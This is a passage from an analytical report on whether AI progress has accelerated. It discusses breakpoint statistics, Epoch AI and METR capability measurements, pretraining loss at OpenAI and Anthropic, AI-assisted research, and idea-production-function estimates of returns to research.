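Here n is the number of models and k is the number of fitted constants, which is two for a straight line and four for a broken one (a, b, d and T). With 12 models, the broken line has to reduce the SSE by about a third to score better than the straight line. The formula assumes independent errors, and its standard justification doesn't fully apply to breakpoints, because T has no effect on the line when d is zero.

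A more direct way to account for the search is to simulate data with no break. The researcher fits a straight line to the real data, generates thousands of artificial series by adding random noise to that line, and searches each one for its best breakpoint. If 20% of these series show an improvement as large as the one in the real data, the evidence for a break is weak. The noise has to resemble the real errors, including any correlation over time. If strong models tend to be followed by more strong models, a simulation with independent noise will produce too few false breaks.

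A third approach is to test how well each line predicts later models. The researcher fits the lines with and without a break to the early data, predicts the later models, adds one model to the early data and repeats. An unnecessary break usually makes these predictions worse, even though it improves the fit to the data already seen.

### How two models can create a false break

Scores at the end of a series strongly influence the second slope, because no later scores constrain the line. Suppose a developer releases a model every quarter and true progress is 10 points a year. The first ten scores differ from the true line by 1, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1, −1 and 1 points. The last two scores are both 3 points too high, perhaps because those models suit the benchmarks unusually well.

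| Data | Line | SSE | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten models | Straight | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| First ten models | Broken | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| All twelve models | Straight | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| All twelve models | Broken | 7.4 | 4.1 |

The BIC correctly selects the straight line with ten models, but with twelve it wrongly selects a break at the ninth model, where progress seems to accelerate from 9.7 to 15.1 points a year. Breaks at the eighth and tenth models also have better BICs than the straight line, so the date of the supposed change is uncertain too. Only new data would reveal the mistake. If a model released a year later is back on the true line, the broken line overestimates its score by 8.7 points and the straight line by 2.5.

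An error of 3 points is realistic, because Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent leading models on its capability index typically extend about 3 points in each direction.

### The acceleration in 2024

In an analysis of models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. It dated this 90% acceleration to April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. If the time horizon had been doubling every seven months, a 40% acceleration would shorten the doubling time to five months.

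OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, between these two dates. Epoch AI says the acceleration roughly coincides with their rise and with developers' growing focus on reinforcement learning. But the estimated date in April is five months before these models came out, so either the estimate is wrong or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

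The early part of the series contains little information about the date of any change. In Epoch AI's data, only four models set a new record between March 2022 and mid-April 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a version of GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 led the index for almost a year, and Epoch AI notes that no model since has led for a third as long. GPT-4's 90% interval in the December data runs from about 115 to 133, which is wider than the whole rise in the best score during those two years.

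In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a more thorough test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. It compared eight curves, including a straight line, a line that could break at a date chosen by the BIC, several smoothly accelerating curves, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. One of the accelerating curves, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

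Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models, then added one observation and repeated the process. Its main criterion was the typical error over the next six months. It also repeated the analysis with different ways of choosing which AI models to include, including one that interpolates between records so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress.

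Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models had an initial lead and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend.

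This is good evidence that progress on the other three measures sped up, but weaker evidence about the form of the change. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate. It judged which curves were close to the best by leaving out individual models or blocks of data and checking whether the ranking changed. It describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test, and it did not try the curves on simulated data with no break in the trend. The prediction tests also overlap, because many of them include the same late models. The idea of splitting the models by type came after reasoning models had done well.

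The split has an important advantage over a breakpoint because the comparison doesn't depend only on the date. Developers released both reasoning and non-reasoning models for about six months. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI, while the best new non-reasoning model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2.

### A jump or a steeper slope

A new method could raise capability once, after which progress returns to its old rate, or it could raise the rate itself. The equation for a series with both effects is:

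y = a + b × t + j × (1 if t ≥ T, otherwise 0) + d × max(0, t − T) + noise

The new constant, j, is the size of the jump. If progress is 6 points a year, a one-off jump of 5 points brings every later milestone forward by ten months. Doubling the slope instead halves the time to every later milestone, so one that was ten years away is now five.

The simpler two-segment regression has no jump term j, so it can only fit a jump near the end of the data as a steeper slope, as it did with the last two models in the invented example. A gradual transition is even harder to identify. If developers spend two years scaling up reinforcement learning from almost nothing, progress may be fast during those years and then slow down again. Until it slows, the data would look like a lasting change of slope.

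Using scores from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The trend lines are based on 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 record-setting non-reasoning models. At its start, the reasoning line is already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line.

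The slope of the non-reasoning line depends heavily on GPT-4, which came out almost a year before the other nine models. The next table shows the same regression without GPT-4.

| | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, points per year | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Reasoning models, points per year | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Jump in September 2024, points | 4.7 | 4.9 |
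| Reasoning line's lead over the extended old trend in June 2026, points | 18.2 | 10.9 |

Leaving out GPT-4 hardly changes the jump but removes most of the difference in slope. That may go too far, since GPT-4's long lead was real and the shorter trend line starts just as the quiet year after its release ended. Still, non-reasoning models improved quickly from February 2024, which fits the April breakpoint better than the arrival of o1. Reasoning models clearly brought a jump, but it is uncertain how much they also raised the rate of progress, because the rate may already have been rising.

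Epoch AI warns that "reasoning" is not a clearly defined category. Within a few months, developers increased reinforcement learning, let models use more compute while answering, and trained them to write out long chains of reasoning. Because these changes happened at about the same time, a breakpoint can't separate their effects.

The industry's best score can also accelerate because of a single company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of posts, observes in a late 2026 entry that the 2024 change was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI and that Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025. If reasoning methods were the cause, each company's trend should change after that company adopted them.

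By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of the frontier's slope had risen again, to 16.6 points a year. A change of that size within three months must come mostly from new models at the end of the series or from revised scores, so it is too early to treat it as another lasting acceleration.

### Could both measures share an artifact?

The ECI and the time horizon both accelerated in 2024, but they are not fully independent evidence of faster progress, because both depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Both could accelerate even if progress on other kinds of work does not.

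The scales of the ECI and time horizons could also create a break. If small improvements in ability move models from 30% to 70% on newer benchmarks more often than the ECI's fitted S-shaped curve implies, the index would exaggerate the distance between recent models. For time horizons, the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could explain a burst of progress, but growth should have slowed once models passed 30 minutes. Leading models had done so by early 2025, and their time horizons continued to grow quickly.

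A distorted scale could change the size of the jump, but it cannot explain why o1 ranked above non-reasoning models released in the same month. The slope is more sensitive to distortion because it depends on distances between models that often took different tests. Progress may also have accelerated only on some kinds of task, since the trend on WeirdML is a straight line.

### Same pretraining loss, different capability

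If post-training caused the acceleration, capability should have risen faster than pretraining alone would predict. Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so comparing the capabilities of models with equal loss shows the effect of later training.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5, which show no obvious break in 2024. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a two-segment trend in which loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a breakpoint in February 2026. A fit with only one breakpoint could miss a smaller one in 2024, but this one gives no sign that better pretraining caused that year's acceleration.

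*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, presents the company's own loss curve and compares losses with capability scores. The table gives four of these comparisons, as listed in the Japanese news summary *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
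| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. The internal version adds many private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones (see the reference page *Epoch AI*). Epoch AI's public scores are 128.8 for GPT-4o and 147.1 for o3, a gap of 18 points.

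The 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 can explain very little of the gap in their scores. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. Even if better pretraining caused that entire rise, a difference of 0.002 would account for less than one point at that rate.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 cover three of the four combinations needed to separate the effects of better pretraining and reasoning training. GPT-4o has neither, GPT-4.5 has only the better pretraining, and o3 has only the reasoning training. The fourth would be a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5's pretraining, which would show whether reinforcement learning adds more when it starts from a stronger model. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the later progress needed both.

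Anthropic's models show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have similar losses but score 130, 133 and 140. DeepSeek's models are an even closer comparison, because DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, at 139.7.

A better training method explains only part of the gain in each comparison. Reasoning models also use extra compute during reinforcement learning and when answering, and pretraining loss reflects neither. Two pretrained models with equal loss on one test text can also differ in other abilities. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so a model that had learned more mathematics could have the same loss and still be a better starting point for reasoning.

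### Capability growth at fixed loss

In November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, extended this comparison to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each pretrained model, adjusted for differences in tokenizers, and fitted this regression:

ECI = constant + p × loss + g × date

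The coefficient p measures how capability changes with loss, and g is the yearly gain at fixed loss. Ivanov estimated g at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over a similar period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. The estimate of g is 52% of that rate, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

The test texts were newer than any of the models' training data, which reduces the risk that the models had memorized them. Ivanov measured loss on three collections (web pages, code and miscellaneous text), and the result hardly depended on which one was used. This partly answers the criticism that OpenAI's loss figures are misleading because newer models train on more code.

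The 52% is only a rough estimate of post-training's share. The coefficient g includes everything that improves scores without lowering loss, such as longer reasoning or pretraining data chosen to suit the benchmarks. Random errors in the measured loss would also shrink the estimated effect of loss and inflate g, as they do with compute. Also, g comes from all 19 models, including small ones, while the 13.3 comes only from record holders. The ratio could therefore be too high or too low if small models improved at a different rate at fixed loss.

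The regression can't show what caused the 2024 acceleration, because all 19 models came out after it, but it does show that the effect of post-training could be large enough to explain it. Adding post-training's 6.9 points a year to the 6.4 of the older non-reasoning trend gives 13.3, exactly the rate for open-weight models. The match is partly luck, because non-reasoning models also benefited from post-training and the older trend describes mostly closed models.

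Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. One reason for doubt is that open-weight developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, which raises capability without lowering pretraining loss. Companies at the frontier can't do this because they have no stronger model to learn from.

The result matters for Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss. Ivanov calculates that if the 52% did apply to the frontier, a cap on loss could at most halve the rate of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because developers would have more reason to invest in post-training, a risk that Anthropic also raises. Some developers might also find ways to raise loss without reducing capability. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss but could still be extremely capable.

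Repeating the regression on closed models would be difficult with the published figures. OpenAI's losses cover only 13 models and are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Loss has also fallen over time, so the effect of loss would again be hard to separate from the effect of the date.

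## Explaining the recent acceleration at OpenAI and Anthropic

Reasoning models were an obvious explanation for the 2024 acceleration. In late 2026, analysts found two more accelerations, one in OpenAI's pretraining loss and one in the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, and they disagree about what caused them.

### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a trend to these figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Their employer, METR, now puts the ratio at four to ten depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*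 (2026).

OpenAI's progress before 2026 was uneven, which a single slope doesn't show. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, released a year or less later. Two years after GPT-4, o3 had only reached 0.902. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that even GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss of 0.876. Improvement resumed in 2026 with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's models have since reached losses below 0.8.

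OpenAI's loss fell quickly once before, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then hardly moved for almost three years. An explanation of the acceleration has to account for both this flat period and the recent fall.

### Why a scaling law predicts a slowdown

For a developer that balances model size and data well, a scaling law can be written in terms of effective compute, which includes better methods:

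L = E + k / C_eff^p

Here E is the loss of a perfect predictor, k is a constant and p sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. If ln(C_eff) grows by r a year, then:

yearly fall in loss = p × r × (L − E)

The gap L − E shrinks as models improve, so steady growth in effective compute reduces loss by less and less. For loss to fall seven times as fast from a lower starting point, the growth rate r has to rise more than sevenfold.

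As an illustration only, the next table converts OpenAI's two slopes into growth in effective compute. The exponent, 0.18, is derived from the corrected Hoffmann formula, which describes other models and other text. The break occurs at a loss of 0.90, and the second slope lasts nine months. Nobody knows E, the loss floor, for OpenAI's code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the problems with using loss as a limit.

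| Assumed E | Yearly growth in effective compute before February 2026 | Yearly growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 13-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.5-fold | 41-fold |

For comparison, fourfold growth in compute and a threefold efficiency gain would together give a 12-fold gain a year. By that standard, the earlier period looks much too slow and the recent one looks close to normal. Halving the exponent would square every figure in the table, making the middle row just under 2-fold before the break and roughly 180-fold after it. OpenAI's pretraining would still appear to have improved unusually slowly before 2026, but whether it is now improving unusually fast depends on the exponent, which outsiders can't measure.

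### Delayed research and unused compute

The LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a similar account in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. On this account, once the company solved its pretraining problems, it could use the improvements and the additional chips at the same time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. The model dates from around March 2026, which is close to METR's breakpoint.

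The dates after Spud also fit this account. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra came five to six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was enough time for one or more further increases in scale. gw calls this account the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its post.

Rough arithmetic supports gw. Two years of ordinary progress at 12-fold a year would leave a 144-fold backlog in effective compute. In the middle row of the table, nine months at the new rate uses up only about sevenfold, or about 50-fold with the smaller exponent. Loss could therefore have fallen this much without research becoming more productive.

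GPT-4.5 fits this account less well, because OpenAI trained a larger model during the supposed pause. But OpenAI's later models returned to a loss of about 0.90, so the company apparently did not build on that run. The account also relies on one executive's description and on what gw calls common knowledge about OpenAI's troubles. OpenAI has not published the compute figures that would confirm it.

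AI assistance could have helped OpenAI solve its pretraining problems, so both explanations could be true. According to Lorica, Pachocki forecasts that AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. This suggests that AI has played a limited role so far, because the forecast would be odd if such a burst had already caused the fall in 2026.

### Possible measurement errors

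OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to make longer tokens, which raises the loss per token.

Suppose the new tokens are 5% longer on OpenAI's code. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.861 with the old tokenizer, and the improvement since GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of almost nothing. Spread over three years, this would raise the old slope to roughly 0.036 a year and cut the ratio between the slopes from seven to about four. An uncorrected tokenizer change in 2024 could therefore exaggerate the acceleration, but it could not create the fall in loss in 2026. A tokenizer change could produce that fall only if OpenAI had switched again, to shorter tokens.

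The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the graph is an artifact. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small sample matters less here than in a comparison between different tests, because every model predicts the same text. An easy sample would lower all the losses together.

The choice of text is a bigger problem. If OpenAI raised the share of code in its training data, loss on code would fall faster than loss on other text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives adjusting the share of code as an example of the routine work that may still improve pretraining. OpenAI's models may also have written part of the test code, which would make that code easier for later models to predict. Losses on several kinds of text, in bits per byte, would settle most of these doubts.

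### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on December 4, 2026. It is a useful comparison even though the company measured it on different text. METR added a discussion of the curve to its original post. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

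This favors gw's account of OpenAI. A company that never stopped improving its pretraining should have no backlog of improvements to release, so its curve should bend less. If a new pretraining method had spread through the industry, or if AI assistance had sped up pretraining research equally at both companies, both curves should have bent sharply. The comparison would be stronger with a third developer, since two companies can differ for many reasons.

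If the smaller acceleration in Anthropic's own loss is real, a backlog does not explain it, but larger models or more productive research could.

### The missing break in capability

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a break at the same time as the one in OpenAI's loss, according to METR's research note of December 5. If pretraining suddenly improved so much faster, capability scores should have sped up too.

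In the note, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens. OpenAI's models would then have improved mainly in this ability while loss was flat, and more through pretraining afterwards. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so they would reflect both kinds of improvement. METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its research reports.

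The first half of this explanation is well supported, because GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but very different scores. The second half requires that gains from reasoning slowed just as gains from pretraining sped up. That would be a convenient coincidence, though less of one if labs have to split the same chips and researchers between the two kinds of training.

Lower loss may also add fewer index points than a comparison of earlier models suggests. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year, over three times the recent growth of the industry's best score. Scores did not rise that fast, so the rate cannot hold at lower losses unless other improvements stopped or reversed. Other changes may explain some of GPT-4.5's lead, and predicting OpenAI's code slightly better may raise a benchmark score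 very little.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For its study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

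The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges that the rate has about doubled, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

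When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures are too low, a real but smaller acceleration would look like a doubling.

AP (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. However, METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely these scores track real-world usefulness. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

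METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the increase in the rate of progress, not 80% of all progress. If Anthropic used to improve by one unit a year and now improves by two, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit, or 40% of the current total. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2 units a year. If the rate has risen only 1.3-fold, AI accounts for 0.24 units, and progress is less than a quarter faster than it would be without AI.

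The 80% figure comes from judgment, not a regression. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the simplest rival explanation, did not cause the acceleration. But it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, when AI systems were weaker. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

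Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking most of this. The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what limits research. Some of these would help to separate the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs. The evaluators' access gives their judgment more weight than an outsider's guess. But one Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favored a non-AI explanation, which is redacted.

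A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers Anthropic's models as of July 15. METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from these models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So the company and its evaluators can disagree about the degree of acceleration even with access to the same private data.

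### One acceleration for each developer

nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for Anthropic's acceleration that requires no AI assistance. Each company's rate of improvement in the public ECI roughly doubled at its own break, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and was close to constant before and after. Anthropic had improved slightly faster than OpenAI before either break, so it also improved faster once both had happened, and it caught up.

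Most people credit the first doubling to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and nobody credited it to coding agents, which were too weak in 2024 to help much. nostalgebraist asks why the second doubling, which looks much the same, should have a different cause. Anthropic may have scaled up its reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. If AI assistance had added a second doubling on top of the first, the industry's frontier might now be moving at four times its original pace, but it is not.

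METR's finding about compute does not refute nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while its total grows at the usual rate. The dates are a problem, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already scored seven points above Claude 3.6 Sonnet in early 2025 with a similar pretraining loss, so Anthropic was benefiting from post-training well before its progress accelerated. The explanation therefore requires a later and much larger increase in reinforcement learning, and no published figures show when Anthropic made one.

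Anthropic's loss curve provides another test. Reinforcement learning hardly changes pretraining loss, so if it caused the whole acceleration, Anthropic's loss should have continued along its old trend. METR sees a slight speed-up in 2026, which suggests that something else contributed too. This is weak evidence because the speed-up is unclear, and a small improvement in pretraining could have accompanied a large one in reasoning.

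### Drawing different lines through the same points

METR's AECI chart has so few points that the choice of trend line matters a lot. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the points in several ways. In METR's trend, Anthropic's models now gain about 29 points a year, which implies that they gained about 15 a year before the acceleration. dprkay suspects that part of the gain was a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models above its earlier Opus family.

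| Line drawn through the points | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's trend with a change of slope | Slope becomes 1.9 times as steep |
| Jump with Mythos, then a new slope | Slope becomes 1.63 times as steep |
| Same, but the slope changes ten weeks later | Slope becomes 1.69 times as steep |
| Models outside the Mythos family only | Slope reaches 34.8 points a year |

In its assessment, METR argues against a jump alone. dprkay accepts this but finds that a jump plus a moderate change in slope fits the points quite well. The ten-week delay gives researchers time to use the new model and their work time to reach the next one. dprkay suspects the real delay is longer, perhaps three to six months for improvements in pretraining. If so, Mythos appeared too late to have caused much of the acceleration so far, and any contribution from AI must have begun with earlier models such as Opus 4.5.

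The models outside the Mythos family improved even faster than those in it. They can't do so for long without overtaking Mythos, which suggests they are temporarily catching up. Anthropic may be distilling Mythos into its smaller models, which would steepen the trend line even if research were no more productive.

dprkay's own best guess is that the rate was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. It is a reasonable guess, but error bars this wide could also hide a single straight line or a smooth curve, as dprkay acknowledges. Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest.

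### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

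If writing code were the main limit on research, Google's progress should have sped up noticeably. Experiments, compute and decisions about what to try may limit research more than coding does. Google's tools could also have been less useful than Anthropic's, in which case the AI explanation would predict the difference between the companies.

By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind was calling recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). His statement may be compatible with the October report, since AI could have become more useful within weeks, or could have sped up releases without raising the yearly growth in capability. But the interview gave a general impression rather than figures like those in the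 October report, so it is not enough to overturn the earlier finding.

### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what the rival explanations would lead an analyst to expect. The last row marks which observations are public.

| Explanation | Pretraining loss | Training compute | Timing across developers | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed research and unused compute | Falls fast after a flat period, then slows | Pretraining compute jumps | Only developers with a backlog accelerate | Unchanged |
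| Scaled-up reasoning training | Stays on its old trend | A larger share goes to reinforcement learning | Each developer accelerates once, when it scales up | Unchanged |
| A larger family of models | Drops once, then returns to its old trend | The largest training run jumps | Follows each developer's release of a larger model | Unchanged |
| AI speeding up research | Falls faster at equal compute if AI helps with pretraining | Total growth can stay the same | Developers with the best AI tools accelerate first, and keep accelerating | Rises |
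| Measurement error | The break disappears on other texts | No consistent pattern | Follows changes in tokenizers or benchmarks | Unchanged |
| Public observations | Partly public: OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves, on different texts | Not public: METR saw Anthropic's figures | Public: release dates and ECI scores | Mostly private: Google's summary and METR's overall judgment are public |

For OpenAI's loss, the explanation in the first row fits the public evidence best. It accounts for the flat period, the date of the break and the contrast with Anthropic, and it assumes only ordinary progress that arrived late. The case for AI assistance is stronger at Anthropic, because METR examined compute and interviewed researchers before reaching its judgment. But scaled-up reasoning training, a larger model family and AI assistance could each have contributed to the rise in AECI, and the public scores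 aren't enough to separate their effects.

The most useful missing number is training compute. Raschka asks for OpenAI's losses plotted against FLOP instead of release dates. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, larger training runs explain the acceleration. If they lie well below it, better methods or data must have helped. OpenAI could also train its 2024 recipe with 2026 compute to measure how much its methods have improved.

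Productivity is harder to measure than compute. Companies can count how many tokens their researchers use, and dprkay reads one of OpenAI's charts as showing that use roughly doubled between July 10 and August 15, 2026. At the 90th percentile, token use reached about $7,500 per researcher per day. But researchers could use twice as many tokens without making twice as many discoveries.

New models will also test gw's account. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, according to overfeed.news, and OpenAI has already trained a model with a loss of about 0.76. A further fall of 0.06 would take about five months at the rate since February 2026, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. If OpenAI is using up a backlog, the fall should slow once the backlog is gone, whereas a lasting rise in research productivity could keep it going.

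## Measuring what research effort contributes

Software progress comes from researchers who think of new methods, the compute they use to test them and, increasingly, AI systems that do part of the work. Growth economics has a standard formula for how much extra progress a company gets by increasing these inputs. Most forecasts of what happens once AI can do the research itself use the same formula.

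### The idea production function

The economist Charles Jones introduced the formula in 1995 to describe how research raises a country's productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compare ways of fitting it to data. In their notation, it is:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency achieved so far, I is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but λ may be lower because people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β (unrelated to the β in the scaling law) measures how much harder new ideas are to find as efficiency rises. If β is 1, the same team improves efficiency half as fast once efficiency has doubled.

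The returns to research, r, are λ/β. When efficiency and inputs both grow at constant rates, the right-hand side of the formula has to stay constant, so λ × g_I = β × g_A, and:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

where g_A and g_I are the growth rates on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency triples each year while research inputs double, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. If both triple, r is 1.

AI companies use several research inputs, which grow at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI assistants, weighting the growth of each by its share of research spending. Companies do not publish these shares. But staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham's team assumes that total inputs tripled each year. If software progress was also threefold a year, r is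 about 1, but it rises to 2.1 if progress was tenfold, which is Anson Ho's best guess.

### The threshold at r = 1

Suppose that AI systems can do all of the research and the amount of compute stays fixed. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input grows in step with efficiency. Putting A in place of I gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

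When r is above 1, λ is larger than β and each improvement speeds up the next. Progress slows when r is below 1, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
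| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 6 months | 7.6 | 9.5 | 12.0 | 15.1 |

In the first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that an unlimited number would fit into 29 months. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but only after efficiency had potentially risen a great deal. Self-sustaining acceleration like this, with no growth in compute, is called a software intelligence explosion.

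The threshold of 1 depends on strong assumptions. Methods that reduce the compute needed to train models must also reduce the compute needed to run them, and AI researchers must be able to make progress without more compute for experiments. The calculation counts only the number of AI researchers. If better methods also make them more capable, the loop could sustain itself at a lower r.

### Estimates of r

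The best-known estimate, from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is for the US economy. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own central estimate, which assumes λ is 1, is 0.32. At either value, keeping productivity growing at a steady rate takes a rapidly growing number of researchers.

Erdil and colleagues refitted these data with a model that allows for random variation in progress, and did the same for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They also made rougher estimates for four other kinds of software.

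| Field | r from dividing growth rates | Fitted r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.27 | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if λ is positive |
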